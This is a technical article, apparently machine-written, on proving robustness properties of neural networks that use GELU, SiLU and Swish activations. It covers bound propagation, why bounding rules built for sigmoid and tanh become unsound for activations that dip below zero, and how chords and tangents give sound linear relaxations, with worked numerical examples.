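# Verifying neural networks with GELU, SiLU and Swish activations

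## The verification problem and the shape of GELU and SiLU

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given region. A network is a chain of layers, and each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. Weighted sums are easy to reason about exactly, so nearly all of the difficulty comes from the activation function. Most verification methods were developed around a simple one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

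GELU, SiLU and the wider Swish family are smooth relatives of ReLU and almost indistinguishable from it for large inputs. As negative inputs approach zero, these functions fall to a minimum below the axis and then rise. This dip invalidates bounding rules that require a function never to decrease. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, list GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers as users of GELU, and LLaMA, YOLOv4 and the larger versions of YOLOv7 as users of Swish or its variants. The first members of these families of language models, image classifiers and object detectors date from 2018 to 2023, so the list is not direct evidence about the newest closed models.

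### Stating the problem

Take a network f that receives an image x and returns one score per class, the highest score being its prediction. Suppose it classifies a particular image x₀ correctly, as class c. The question is whether the prediction can change when somebody alters every pixel by a small amount, at most ε. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, express this through the worst-case margin between the correct class and its rivals:

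h(x) = min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_i(x) )

The property holds if h(x) > 0 for every x whose pixels are each within ε of the corresponding pixels of x₀. An instance is an image together with its region, and it is verified if a verifier has proved that the property holds.

Testing cannot replace the proof because the region contains too many images to test. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and if each can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the region contains 3⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10³⁷⁴.

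Kern and colleagues treat the same problem as a search for the largest violation of a property. They write the property as a linear inequality aᵀy ≤ d on the network's output y and maximize aᵀy − d over the region. If the maximum is zero or less, the property holds. Classification requires one such inequality for each incorrect class, with the vector a chosen so that aᵀy is that class's score minus the correct class's score.

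### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

Shi and colleagues note that finding the exact maximum is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. The online guide *Beyond ReLU* explains how this growth arises in ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative can be either on or off, so n such neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of states, each with its own linear problem to solve.

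Verifiers therefore usually compute a bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. A sound bound holds for every input in the region, so a sound method never reports a false property as proved. A complete method also settles every case, given enough time, with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete method may stop without an answer. For example, if an incomplete verifier returns a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin, some altered image may fool the network, or the true minimum may be positive and the bound too loose to show it.

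Branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, narrows this gap. It can close the gap entirely for ReLU, because ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. GELU is curved on every interval, so splitting shrinks its relaxation error but never eliminates it.

### One backward step of bound propagation

A neuron's pre-activation, z, is the input to its activation function. Before a verifier can bound the activation, it needs a pre-activation interval [l, u], a proven range for z over the whole input region. It computes this interval by treating the neuron as the network's output and bounding it from above and below. Every layer needs such a pass through the layers before it, so Kern and colleagues give the running time as quadratic in the number of layers.

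With [l, u] in hand, the verifier replaces the activation f by a linear relaxation, two straight lines that enclose it:

p·z + q ≤ f(z) ≤ r·z + s  for every z in [l, u]

Bound propagation then works backwards from the output. Suppose the verifier has already established that

h ≥ Σⱼ Aⱼ f(zⱼ) + C

where j runs over the neurons of a layer and the Aⱼ are known coefficients. It wants to remove f and keep a valid lower bound. If Aⱼ is positive, a smaller f(zⱼ) makes the right-hand side smaller, so the safe replacement is the lower line. If Aⱼ is negative, the right-hand side is smallest when f(zⱼ) is largest, and the safe replacement is the upper line. Writing Aⱼ⁺ for max(Aⱼ, 0) and Aⱼ⁻ for min(Aⱼ, 0), the two cases combine into the formula that Shi and colleagues use:

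h ≥ Σⱼ (Aⱼ⁺ pⱼ + Aⱼ⁻ rⱼ) zⱼ + Σⱼ (Aⱼ⁺ qⱼ + Aⱼ⁻ sⱼ) + C

Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes that sum exactly, without any loss, and repeats the step one layer further back. Eventually only the image remains, in the form h(x) ≥ A₀·x + C₀. The smallest value of this expression over the region is

A₀·x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + C₀

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It corresponds to moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin.

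A toy network makes the role of the sign concrete. Let the image have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each free to vary between −0.5 and 0.5. Two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is

h = GELU(z₁) − GELU(z₂) + 1

Both pre-activation intervals are [−1, 1], where GELU lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 0.3413. A lower bound on h uses the lower line for the first neuron, whose coefficient is +1, and the upper line for the second, whose coefficient is −1. This gives h ≥ z₁/2 − z₂/2 − 0.3413 + 1, which simplifies to x₂ + 0.6587. The bound is smallest at x₂ = −0.5, where it equals 0.1587, so the property holds.

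If the verifier had used the lower line for both neurons, it would have wrongly concluded that the margin is at least 0.5, when the true margin at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5 is 0.1587. Simple ranges are safe but too weak here. GELU runs from −0.1700 to 0.8413 on [−1, 1], and combining the worst value of each neuron gives 1 − 0.1700 − 0.8413 = −0.0113, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. The lines give a tighter bound because they preserve how both neurons depend on the same pixels.

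### Definitions

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all have the form of an input multiplied by a gate, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out. The gate is a function that never decreases and goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. For ReLU it is a sudden step at zero. The others use smooth gates:

- GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x.
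- SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function.
- Swish(x) = x·σ(βx), where β is a constant or a number learned in training.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU as the average output, x·Φ(x), of a neuron that keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise replaces it with zero. They also named SiLU in passing. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) studied SiLU in its own right in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found Swish through an automated search over candidate formulas. Swish equals SiLU at β = 1 and the linear function x/2 at β = 0, and it approaches ReLU as β grows.

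For any positive β, Swish(x) = SiLU(βx)/β, so a Swish curve is a SiLU curve scaled by 1/β in both directions. Dividing the coordinates of any point on the SiLU curve, such as its minimum, by β gives the matching point on the Swish curve. A verifier has to read β from the trained network. In one image model, a Mobile NASNet-A, Ramachandran and colleagues found trained values spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1, so neurons in the same network can have their minimums in different places.

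Mish, a later relative, is x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)). Its minimum is about −0.309, near x = −1.19.

### Derivatives and constants

For GELU, let φ be the standard normal density, which is the derivative of Φ. The product rule gives the slope, and the fact that φ′(x) = −x·φ(x) gives the curvature, in the form that also appears in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020):

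GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + x·φ(x)

GELU″(x) = 2φ(x) − x²·φ(x) = φ(x)·(2 − x²)

For SiLU the corresponding fact is σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the derivatives are

SiLU′(x) = σ(x)·[1 + x(1 − σ(x))]

SiLU″(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·[2 + x(1 − 2σ(x))] = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·[2 − x·tanh(x/2)]

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* shows without calculus that a minimum exists. The function is negative for every negative x and approaches zero as x goes to −∞, so a continuous curve must have a lowest point in between. The slope is zero at that point. For GELU, this gives Φ(x) = −x·φ(x), which has to be solved numerically and yields x ≈ −0.7518. For SiLU, it gives x = −1 − eˣ, so x ≈ −1.2785. SiLU equals exactly x + 1 at that point, which is why its minimum value, −0.2785, has the same decimals.

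An inflection point is where a curve switches between bending upward (convex) and bending downward (concave). GELU has inflection points at ±√2, where 2 − x² = 0. SiLU has them at ±2.3994, the solutions of x·tanh(x/2) = 2. Each function's slope reaches its maximum and minimum at these points.

| | GELU | SiLU | Swish, β > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation minimum at | −0.7518 | −1.2785 | −1.2785/β |
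| Value there | −0.1700 | −0.2785 | −0.2785/β |
| Inflection points | ±1.4142 | ±2.3994 | ±2.3994/β |
| Smallest slope | −0.1289 | −0.0998 | −0.0998 |
| Largest slope | 1.1289 | 1.0998 | 1.0998 |
| Second derivative at 0 | 0.7979 | 0.5 | β/2 |

The SiLU column agrees with the rounded figures of Elfwing and colleagues, who report a minimum of about −0.28 at −1.28 and slopes between about −0.1 and 1.1.

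Both curves are concave on the far left, convex through the middle, and concave again on the right. Each has its minimum in the convex part. This shape makes some questions about an interval easy to answer exactly. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), for example, finds the largest and smallest slopes of GELU on [l, u] by evaluating the slope only at l, at u, and at whichever of ±√2 lie between them. Unlike ReLU, GELU can enlarge the difference between two inputs, by almost 13 per cent, because its slope can exceed 1. A proof that assumes a maximum slope of 1 is therefore unsound for GELU.

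A verifier also cannot treat the dip as a rare case. Ramachandran and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, an image classifier, with Swish at β = 1 and plotted the inputs to its activation functions. A large share fell between −5 and 0, where the dip is.

### The left half determines the right

GELU and SiLU share a symmetry that is easy to miss in a plot. Split the gate into ½ and a remainder:

GELU(x) = x/2 + x·(Φ(x) − ½)

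SiLU(x) = x/2 + (x/2)·tanh(x/2)

In both lines the last term is even, meaning that it has the same value at x and at −x, because it is a product of two factors that each change sign. Subtracting the value at −x from the value at x therefore leaves

f(x) − f(−x) = x

The function satisfies f(x) = x + f(−x), so its values at negative inputs determine its values at positive ones. Differentiating gives f′(x) + f′(−x) = 1, so the largest slope is one minus the smallest, which matches the table, and the curvature is the same at x and −x. The dip has a counterpart on the right, where GELU falls below the line y = x by at most 0.1700, at x = 0.7518.

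The identity lets a verifier turn a relaxation on one interval into a relaxation on the mirror-image interval. If the line p·z + q lies below f on [l, u], then the line (1 − p)·z + q lies below f on [−u, −l]. The same holds for upper lines, and the area between the two lines doesn't change. An implementation that handles the left side correctly can therefore derive the right side from it. The identity also explains why both lines in the toy network had slope ½. On any interval [−a, a], the chord, the straight line through the curve's two end points, rises by a over a width of 2a.

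Swish has the same symmetry for every β. Mish lacks it because its slope at zero is 0.6, and the identity requires a slope of ½ there.

### Exact GELU and its approximations

Φ has no elementary formula, and Hendrycks and Gimpel offered two substitutes for GELU:

½x·(1 + tanh[√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³)])

x·σ(1.702x)

They used the tanh version in every experiment of the paper, so the original evidence for GELU comes from networks that only approximated x·Φ(x). It is less clear which version is more common today. *Beyond ReLU* says most frameworks use the tanh formula, while *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) says many modern frameworks provide the exact function and the approximation remains in older code and on some hardware. The only safe way to tell which version applies is to check the code of the network being verified.

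The tanh version differs from exact GELU by at most about 0.00047, at x ≈ ±2.70, where it lies above the exact curve. Around x = ±1.36 it lies below by about 0.00023. Its minimum is almost the same as that of exact GELU. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) reports a minimum of about −0.17 at x ≈ −0.75 using the tanh formula, which is also correct for the exact function at that precision. The sigmoid version is much less accurate, with a largest difference of about 0.020 at x ≈ ±2.27. It is Swish with β = 1.702, so its minimum is −0.1636 and its slope stays between −0.0998 and 1.0998.

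These differences are small, but a proof holds only for the function that the verifier bounded. A good relaxation touches the curve, and a line that touches exact GELU from below at x = 1.36 passes above the tanh version there, so it is unsound for a network that runs that version. The errors can also add up. If a neuron in the next layer sums 1,000 GELU outputs with weights of size 0.05, a difference of 0.00047 in each output could shift the sum by as much as 0.024, enough to overturn a narrow margin.

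For the tanh version, lowering every lower line by 0.00024 and raising every upper line by 0.00048 gives one relaxation that is valid for both functions and only slightly looser. For the sigmoid version, the same adjustment loosens the relaxation about forty times as much, so it is better to bound x·σ(1.702x) directly. For networks that replace GELU with a different function, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* instead bounds the difference between the original and its replacement.

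## Why bounds made for rising functions fail

Sigmoid and tanh were the first smooth activation functions that verifiers widely supported. Both rise everywhere, and both are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. When rules designed for them are applied to GELU and SiLU, they can miss the lowest value on an interval, produce a line that crosses the curve, or produce a line that touches the curve at the wrong point. Only the first error occurs because GELU falls before it rises. The other two come from curvature and would remain if GELU rose everywhere.

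### Ranges

A function is monotonically increasing if it never decreases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) lists both ReLU and the sigmoid as examples. On [l, u], such a function ranges from f(l) to f(u), so two evaluations give its exact range. Interval bound propagation passes ranges like these from layer to layer. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) calls it the simplest way to obtain pre-activation bounds.

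On [−2, 0], GELU is −0.0455 at the left end and 0 at the right end, but it falls to −0.1700 in between. A verifier that evaluates only the ends can therefore prove something false. If the margin is GELU(z) + 0.1, the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0545, while the true minimum is −0.0700. *Beyond ReLU* calls the resulting bounds overly loose, but they are too narrow and therefore unsound.

GELU decreases throughout [−2, −1], so the same procedure returns a lower limit of −0.0455 and an upper limit of −0.1587. No number lies in that range, and a verifier that doesn't check for empty ranges can derive any conclusion from it.

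GELU falls to a single minimum and then rises, so its largest value on an interval is always at one of the ends. Its smallest value is at that minimum if the interval contains it, and otherwise at an end. Adding one stored constant and one comparison per neuron is therefore enough to make the range exact.

### Slopes

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced the verifier DeepPoly, which has an explicit rule for the sigmoid and tanh. The rule applies to any smooth function g whose slope is positive everywhere and whose curve changes from convex to concave at zero. It uses two slopes, that of the chord and the smaller of the slopes at the two ends:

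λ = (g(u) − g(l)) / (u − l)

λ′ = min( g′(l), g′(u) )

The lower line starts at the left end of the curve, with slope λ if l > 0 and slope λ′ otherwise. The upper line ends at the right end of the curve, with slope λ if u ≤ 0 and slope λ′ otherwise.

On [−2, 2], the sigmoid has a slope of 0.105 at both ends. The rule gives a lower line that climbs from 0.119 to 0.539 and an upper line that climbs from 0.461 to 0.881. Both are sound because the sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens in both directions, so its smallest slope on any interval is at an end. The sigmoid starts at the same point as the lower line and is always at least as steep, so it never drops below the line.

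GELU's smallest slope is instead at the inflection point −√2, inside the interval. The slopes at the ends of [−2, 2] are −0.0852 and 1.0852, so DeepPoly's rule would choose −0.0852 and draw the lower line

−0.0455 − 0.0852·(z + 2)

GELU starts to fall more steeply just to the right of −2, so it drops below this line at once and stays below it until z ≈ −0.60. The supposed lower bound is wrong on that whole stretch, which is more than a third of the interval. The error is largest near z = −1.01, where the line is at −0.130 and the curve at −0.158. At GELU's minimum, the line is at −0.1519 and the curve at −0.1700.

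The upper line is sound but of little use. It passes through GELU(2) = 1.9545 with a negative slope, so it rises to 2.295 at z = −2, where the curve is at −0.0455. A flat line at 1.9545 would be tighter. The area between the rule's upper line and the curve is 6.96, compared with 2.28 for the chord, which is also a sound upper line here.

Replacing λ′ with the true smallest slope on the interval, −0.1289, makes both lines sound, because the argument about steepness then holds again. However, the resulting relaxation has an area of 10.06, whereas two parallel lines of slope ½ enclose the curve in an area of 3.82.

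### Touching points

Another way to build a relaxation is to fix the slope first and then shift the line until it just touches the curve. Kern and colleagues express the shift needed for an upper line of slope m as

b = max of f(z) − m·z over [l, u]

For an activation f on the interval [l, u], the intercept of the tightest upper line with slope m is the maximum of f(x) − mx. This maximum is at l, at u, or at a point inside the interval where the curve has slope m. A lower line needs the minimum of the same expression over the same candidates. The rule is sound only if the verifier checks every candidate, so it matters how many points on the curve have a given slope.

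The sigmoid has each slope between 0 and ¼ at exactly two points, equally far from zero. The tangent at the left point, where the curve is convex, can serve as a lower bound, and the tangent at the right point, where the curve is concave, can serve as an upper bound. A program written for the sigmoid can rely on the lower bound's point being on the left and the upper bound's on the right.

GELU's slope tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right, so the count depends on the slope:

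- Between −0.1289 and 0, there are two points, one on each side of −√2.
- From 0 to 1, there is one point, in the convex middle.
- Between 1 and 1.1289, there are two points, one on each side of √2.
- Outside these ranges there are none, apart from a single point at each of the two extreme slopes.

Where GELU has the same negative slope at two points, the left point is in the concave tail and the right point is in the convex middle, the reverse of the sigmoid's order. A lower line with that slope must therefore touch the curve at the right point. For example, GELU has slope −0.0852 at both −2 and about −1.01. The tangent at −2 is exactly the unsound DeepPoly line, and using the tangent at −1.01 instead lowers the line by 0.028 and makes it sound.

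A numerical search can make the same kind of mistake with an upper line. The equation GELU′(z) = m has no elementary solution, so an implementation may search for a root step by step and stop when it finds one. For m = −0.1 on [−2.5, −1], the equation has two roots, at about −1.86 and −1.08. If the search finds only −1.08, the best remaining candidate for the point where the line meets the curve is the right end of the interval, and the line through it passes 0.014 below the curve at −1.86.

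### Monotonicity and curvature

Applying DeepPoly's rule to GELU on other intervals shows that errors in the range and errors in the lines occur independently:

| Interval | GELU on the interval | Range from the two ends | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −2] | falls, concave | reversed | sound | unsound |
| [−1, 0] | falls then rises, convex | too narrow | sound | sound |
| [0.2, 1.2] | rises, convex | exact | unsound | sound |
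| [1.5, 3] | rises, concave | exact | sound | sound |
| [−2, 2] | falls then rises, mixed curvature | too narrow | unsound | sound |

GELU rises throughout [0.2, 1.2], yet the lower line fails there. To the right of zero, the rule uses the chord as the lower line, which is safe if the curve is concave. GELU is still convex on this interval, so the chord lies above it. At z = 0.7, the chord is at 0.589 and the curve is at 0.531. On [−1, 0], GELU falls and then rises, so its values at the endpoints don't give its range. Both lines are still sound, because the curve is convex there, as the rule assumes to the left of zero.

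Adding a linear term to GELU shows the same thing for every interval. GELU(z) + 0.2z rises everywhere, because its smallest slope is 0.0711. Adding 0.2z to any line below GELU gives a line below this rising function, and the relaxation area stays the same. Bounding GELU with lines is therefore exactly as hard as bounding the rising function, and DeepPoly's lower line on [−2, 2] goes above both by up to 0.028. Monotonicity ensures that the ends of an interval give the function's range, but the soundness of a line depends on curvature.

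Singh and colleagues' soundness proof fits this division. It uses concavity to justify the chord, and the rise and then fall of the function's slope to justify the line of slope λ′. Monotonicity matters where DeepPoly stores [g(l), g(u)] as the neuron's output range and requires that range to contain every value the two lines allow. For GELU on [−2, 2], the lines reach down to −0.386 and up to 2.295, both well outside the stored range.

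Some arguments developed for the sigmoid carry over to GELU intact. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, define a class of S-shaped functions by four conditions, and GELU violates three of them: it has two inflection points, its slope can be negative, and its slope at −z differs from its slope at z. Two of their results hold anyway:

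- If the chord is a sound upper line, it is the best one, because every other sound upper line must be at least as high at both ends.
- If the tangent at the midpoint of the interval is a sound upper line, no other has a smaller area, because the area under a line depends only on its height at the midpoint.

Biktairov and Deshmukh's *SOL* extends the midpoint argument to arbitrary functions, without assuming that they rise. An upper line is optimal exactly when it touches, at the midpoint, the upper edge of the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the curve. Roth's description of the best relaxation of a single neuron doesn't require a rising function either, because it uses only the greatest convex function below the curve and the smallest concave function above it.

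Henriksen and Lomuscio's quick test for whether the chord is a sound upper bound fails for GELU. For an S-shaped function, the chord is sound if the curve's slope at the right end is at least the chord's slope. GELU passes this test on [−3, −0.7], where its slope at the right end is 0.023 and the chord's slope is −0.072. But at z = −2, the curve is at −0.0455, above the chord at −0.076. The test doesn't account for GELU's concave left tail, which the sigmoid doesn't have, so GELU also needs a matching check at the left end.

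### Bounding the factors separately

A verifier can avoid these special rules by splitting the activation function into simpler parts. SiLU is the product of z and σ(z), and standard methods can bound each factor. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, call a function factorable if it can be built from sums, products and known functions of one variable. A program can bound any such function piece by piece without working out where the function dips or bends, and the result is sound if the rule for each piece is sound.

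The simplest way to bound a product is to multiply the ranges of its factors. The course slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* define the product of two intervals as the interval from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their end points. SiLU is the product zσ(z). For z in [−2, 2], σ(z) lies in [0.1192, 0.8808], so the rule gives [−1.7616, 1.7616], while the true range is [−0.2785, 1.7616].

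The lower limit is more than six times too low because it combines z = −2 with σ(z) = 0.8808, a value the sigmoid has only at z = 2. Once the program has a separate interval for each factor, it treats the factors as independent, although both depend on the same z. Set-based arithmetic cannot account for a variable occurring more than once in an expression, which Wilhelm and colleagues call the dependency problem.

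Linear bounds keep part of the connection. Both z + 2 and σ(z) − 0.1192 are at least zero on the interval, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives

z·σ(z) ≥ 0.1192z − 2σ(z) + 0.2384

The term −2σ(z) is smallest when σ(z) is largest, so the verifier replaces σ(z) with its upper line, 0.105z + 0.6708. The result is a lower line for SiLU:

SiLU(z) ≥ −0.0908z − 1.1032

The line's lowest value on the interval is −1.285, which is tighter than the bound of −1.7616 but still far from SiLU's true minimum of −0.2785. At z = 0, where SiLU is zero, the line is at −1.10. Starting instead from 2 − z and 0.8808 − σ(z), which are also never negative on the interval, gives a line with a different slope but the same value at zero.

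Most of that gap comes from the multiplication. Even with the exact value σ(0) = 0.5, the inequality gives −0.76 at z = 0, and using the sigmoid's upper line instead lowers the bound by another 0.34. The inequality has to hold for every pair of values in the rectangle formed by the two intervals. One corner combines z = −2 with σ = 0.8808, giving −1.7616, and the opposite corner combines z = 2 with σ = 0.1192, giving 0.2384. The point z = 0, σ = 0.5 is halfway between them, so a linear lower bound that holds at both corners can be no higher there than the average of the two products, −0.7616. The sigmoid's lines restore some information about how σ(z) changes with z, but the inequality still has to hold at these two corners, which the network can never reach.

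Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, work through a wider example, SiLU on [−1.5, 5.5], using the bounds that the verification library auto_LiRPA would produce. With coefficients rounded to two decimals, the sigmoid lies between 0.11z + 0.35 and 0.22z + 0.51, and the product rule leads to

−0.15z − 0.495 ≤ SiLU(z) ≤ 0.825z + 0.96

The upper line is almost as good as the chord. The lower line slopes downward although SiLU climbs to 5.48, and at the right end it is at −1.32. The relaxation area is about 23.8, roughly four times the smallest possible area of 5.9. (The rounding also puts the printed lower line 0.004 above the curve at the left end, so a verifier would have to keep more digits or round outward.)

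Paulsen and Wang attribute the looseness to the approximation error in the sigmoid's bounding lines, which partly hides the relationship between the two factors. In their example, however, that error accounts for little of the looseness. At the midpoint, z = 2, the lower line is 2.56 below the SiLU curve, and using the sigmoid's exact value there would narrow that gap by only 0.10. Better sigmoid lines would therefore barely help, whereas bounding SiLU as a single function removes the product step. Paulsen and Wang do this, as do Biktairov and Deshmukh, who call the bounds from decomposition significantly suboptimal. Wilhelm and colleagues also derive the tightest convex and concave bounds for SiLU and GELU directly.

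Decomposition also has trouble with functions defined by cases. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of the exponential linear unit (ELU), which uses one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones. ELU is hard to decompose because the condition that chooses between the formulas is not a sum, a product or a known function of one variable. Decomposition is still a fallback for functions without a relaxation of their own. In the 2026 comparison by Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN, a verifier that tunes its relaxations by gradient descent, still decomposes Mish into many elementary functions, which increases the network's effective depth and therefore the running time.

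## Bounding the activation on one interval, case by case

Given a pre-activation interval [l, u], a verifier needs the range of the activation function f and a linear relaxation, meaning lines that bound f from above and below on the interval. One formula gives the range. The lines require more cases because they depend on the curvature of f, although the symmetry of GELU and SiLU removes many of these cases.

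### The exact range

Let m be the activation minimum. The smallest value of f on [l, u] is at m if the interval contains it and otherwise at the end nearest to m, and the largest value is at one of the two ends. To put this into one formula, clip m to the interval, which means moving it to the nearest end if it lies outside:

m* = min( max(m, l), u )

range of f on [l, u] = [ f(m*), max( f(l), f(u) ) ]

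For GELU on [−3, −2], m* is −2 and the range is [−0.0455, −0.0040]. On [0.2, 1.2], m* is 0.2 and the range is [0.1159, 1.0619]. On [−2, 2], m* is m and the range is [−0.1700, 1.9545].

The stored lower limit should be rounded down. GELU's minimum is about −0.1699712, so −0.16998 is a safe limit, but −0.16997 is slightly too high. LeanDojo's *GELU Operator Bounds*, documentation for code written in the proof language Lean, describes a function that evaluates GELU at both ends of the interval and at the minimum. It states that this calculation does not prove that the result encloses the exact GELU. The code uses rounded arithmetic and the tanh approximation, so a proof would have to account for the errors from both.

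Another approach rewrites the activation so that the simpler rule for rising functions still applies. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) writes a function that falls and rises as P − N, where neither P nor N ever decreases. For GELU, P stays at −0.1700 up to m and then follows the curve. N climbs from −0.1700 on the far left to zero at m and stays there. The network's output is unchanged, but the paper notes that bounding the two parts separately may loosen the result. On [−2, 2], P lies in [−0.1700, 1.9545] and N in [−0.1245, 0], so the upper limit for GELU becomes 2.0790 instead of 1.9545, because it combines P at z = 2 with N at z = −2. The clipping formula avoids this loss with almost no extra computation.

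### Chords and tangents

Where a curve is convex, its chord lies above it and every tangent lies below it; where it is concave, the reverse holds. Let c be the positive inflection point, √2 for GELU and 2.3994 for SiLU. The curve is concave in the left tail (below −c), convex in the middle (from −c to c), and concave in the right tail (above c).

If [l, u] lies entirely in the middle region, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent at any point of [l, u]. If it lies entirely in either tail, the lower line is the chord and the upper line is a tangent at any point of [l, u]. These rules are easy to swap by accident, and LeanDojo's description assigns the chord to the upper bound on a concave stretch. GELU is concave on [−3, −2], and the chord is not an upper bound there, since at z = −2.5 it is at −0.0248 while the curve is higher, at −0.0155.

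Intervals that cross an inflection point need more work, and the answer depends on whether they contain zero.

### Why the chord works whenever the interval contains zero

If l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the chord is a sound upper line, however many inflection points the interval contains. The proof uses only the fact that f(z) = z·g(z) for a gate g that never decreases.

For z between 0 and u, the gate satisfies g(z) ≤ g(u), so

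z·g(z) ≤ z·g(u)

The right-hand side is the straight segment from the origin to the right end of the curve. For z between l and 0, the gate satisfies g(z) ≥ g(l). Multiplying by the negative number z reverses the inequality, so

z·g(z) ≤ z·g(l)

Here the right-hand side is the segment from the left end of the curve to the origin. The curve therefore never rises above these two segments. The chord joins their outer ends, and its height at z = 0 is

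−l·u·( g(u) − g(l) ) / (u − l)

This is never negative, because −l·u ≥ 0 and g(u) ≥ g(l). The chord therefore passes through or above the origin, so it lies on or above both segments and the curve.

The argument needs no derivatives, and it also covers ReLU, Swish with positive β, Mish and both approximations of GELU. A program can therefore use the same upper-line rule for all of them, provided it calculates the chord from the function the network runs.

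Wilhelm and colleagues also conclude, correctly, that the chord is the tightest concave upper bound when the interval contains both inflection points. Their proof relies only on the function falling to its minimum and then rising, which isn't enough. GELU also does this on [−3, −0.7], where the chord passes below part of the curve. The conclusion holds because an interval that contains both inflection points always contains zero.

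The gate gives a lower line just as easily. Since g(z) is at least g(0) to the right of zero and at most g(0) to the left,

f(z) ≥ z·g(0)

for every z. For GELU, SiLU and Swish, this is the line z/2, the tangent at zero. An interval that contains zero therefore always has a sound lower tangent.

### Finding the other tangents

The tangent at zero is one of many possible lower lines. If both ends of the interval are in the convex middle, a tangent at any point of [l, u] is sound. If l is in the left tail, some tangents pass above the curve at l, and the verifier has to exclude them. The limiting tangent touches the curve at a point t in the middle and passes exactly through the left end:

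f(l) = f(t) + f′(t)·(l − t)

The right-hand side is the tangent's height at l. As t increases through the middle, this height changes at the rate f″(t)·(l − t), which is negative, so the height falls. At t = −c, the tangent is too high at l. At t = m, it is flat and lies below the whole curve. Exactly one solution therefore lies between −c and m, and a binary search can find it.

Take GELU with l = −2, where the curve is at −0.0455. The search starts with the bracket from −1.4142 to −0.7518:

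1. The middle of the bracket is −1.083. The tangent there has height −0.058 at l, which is below the curve, so −1.083 becomes the new right end.
2. The middle of the new bracket is −1.249. The tangent there has height −0.040, which is above the curve, so −1.249 becomes the new left end.
3. Further steps narrow the bracket around the solution, t ≈ −1.1808.

After 20 halvings, the bracket is less than one millionth wide. The program should return the bracket's right end, where the tangent has passed the test. The tangent at the left end is always unsound, and the tangent at the centre may be too.

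If the tangent line is on or below the curve at l, it is on or below the curve across the whole left tail, from l to −c. The line is also on or below the curve at −c, and a concave curve that is on or above a line at both ends of an interval stays on or above it in between.

The solution depends only on l, so we write it T(l). For GELU, T(−2) ≈ −1.181, T(−3) ≈ −0.976 and T(−5) ≈ −0.855, and T(l) approaches the point where GELU is smallest as l decreases. A program can tabulate these values once and use them for every GELU neuron, as long as it rounds each one in the direction that keeps the bound sound. For Swish, the corresponding point is T(βl)/β, where T is computed for SiLU.

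The identity f(z) = z + f(−z) turns a tangent at t into a tangent at −t, so the limit for an end u in the right tail is −T(−u) and needs no separate search. On [−2, 2], the sound lower tangents are those that touch GELU between −1.181 and 1.181; on [−3, 2], the range is −0.976 to 1.181.

### Intervals on one side of zero

An interval with u ≤ 0 may cross the left inflection point, so that the curve is concave at first and then convex. In that case the chord can be a sound upper line, a sound lower line or neither. Let s be its slope. Two comparisons decide:

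- The chord is a sound lower line exactly when f′(u) ≤ s.
- The chord is a sound upper line exactly when f′(l) ≤ s.

The lower-line test compares the slopes of the curve and the chord at u. If the curve has the greater slope, it drops below the chord immediately to the left of u, so the chord is not a sound lower bound. Otherwise, the tangent at u lies on or above the chord to the left of u, and the convex part of the curve lies on or above that tangent. The curve is therefore on or above the chord at −c. It meets the chord at l, so the concave part between l and −c also stays on or above the chord. The same reasoning applies to the upper line, starting at l and with above and below exchanged. Tests designed for the sigmoid lack the comparison at l.

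If the chord fails as a lower line, the sound lower tangents touch the curve between T(l) and u. If it fails as an upper line, the sound upper tangents touch the left tail between l and the point whose tangent passes through the curve's endpoint at u. A second binary search finds that point, which is about −1.903 for u = −0.7.

The following table keeps l = −3 and moves u to the right, using GELU throughout.

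| Right end u | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.414 | chord | tangent |
| −1.414 to −0.976 | chord | tangent |
| −0.976 to −0.083 | tangent | tangent |
| −0.083 to 0 | tangent | chord |
| above 0 | tangent | chord |

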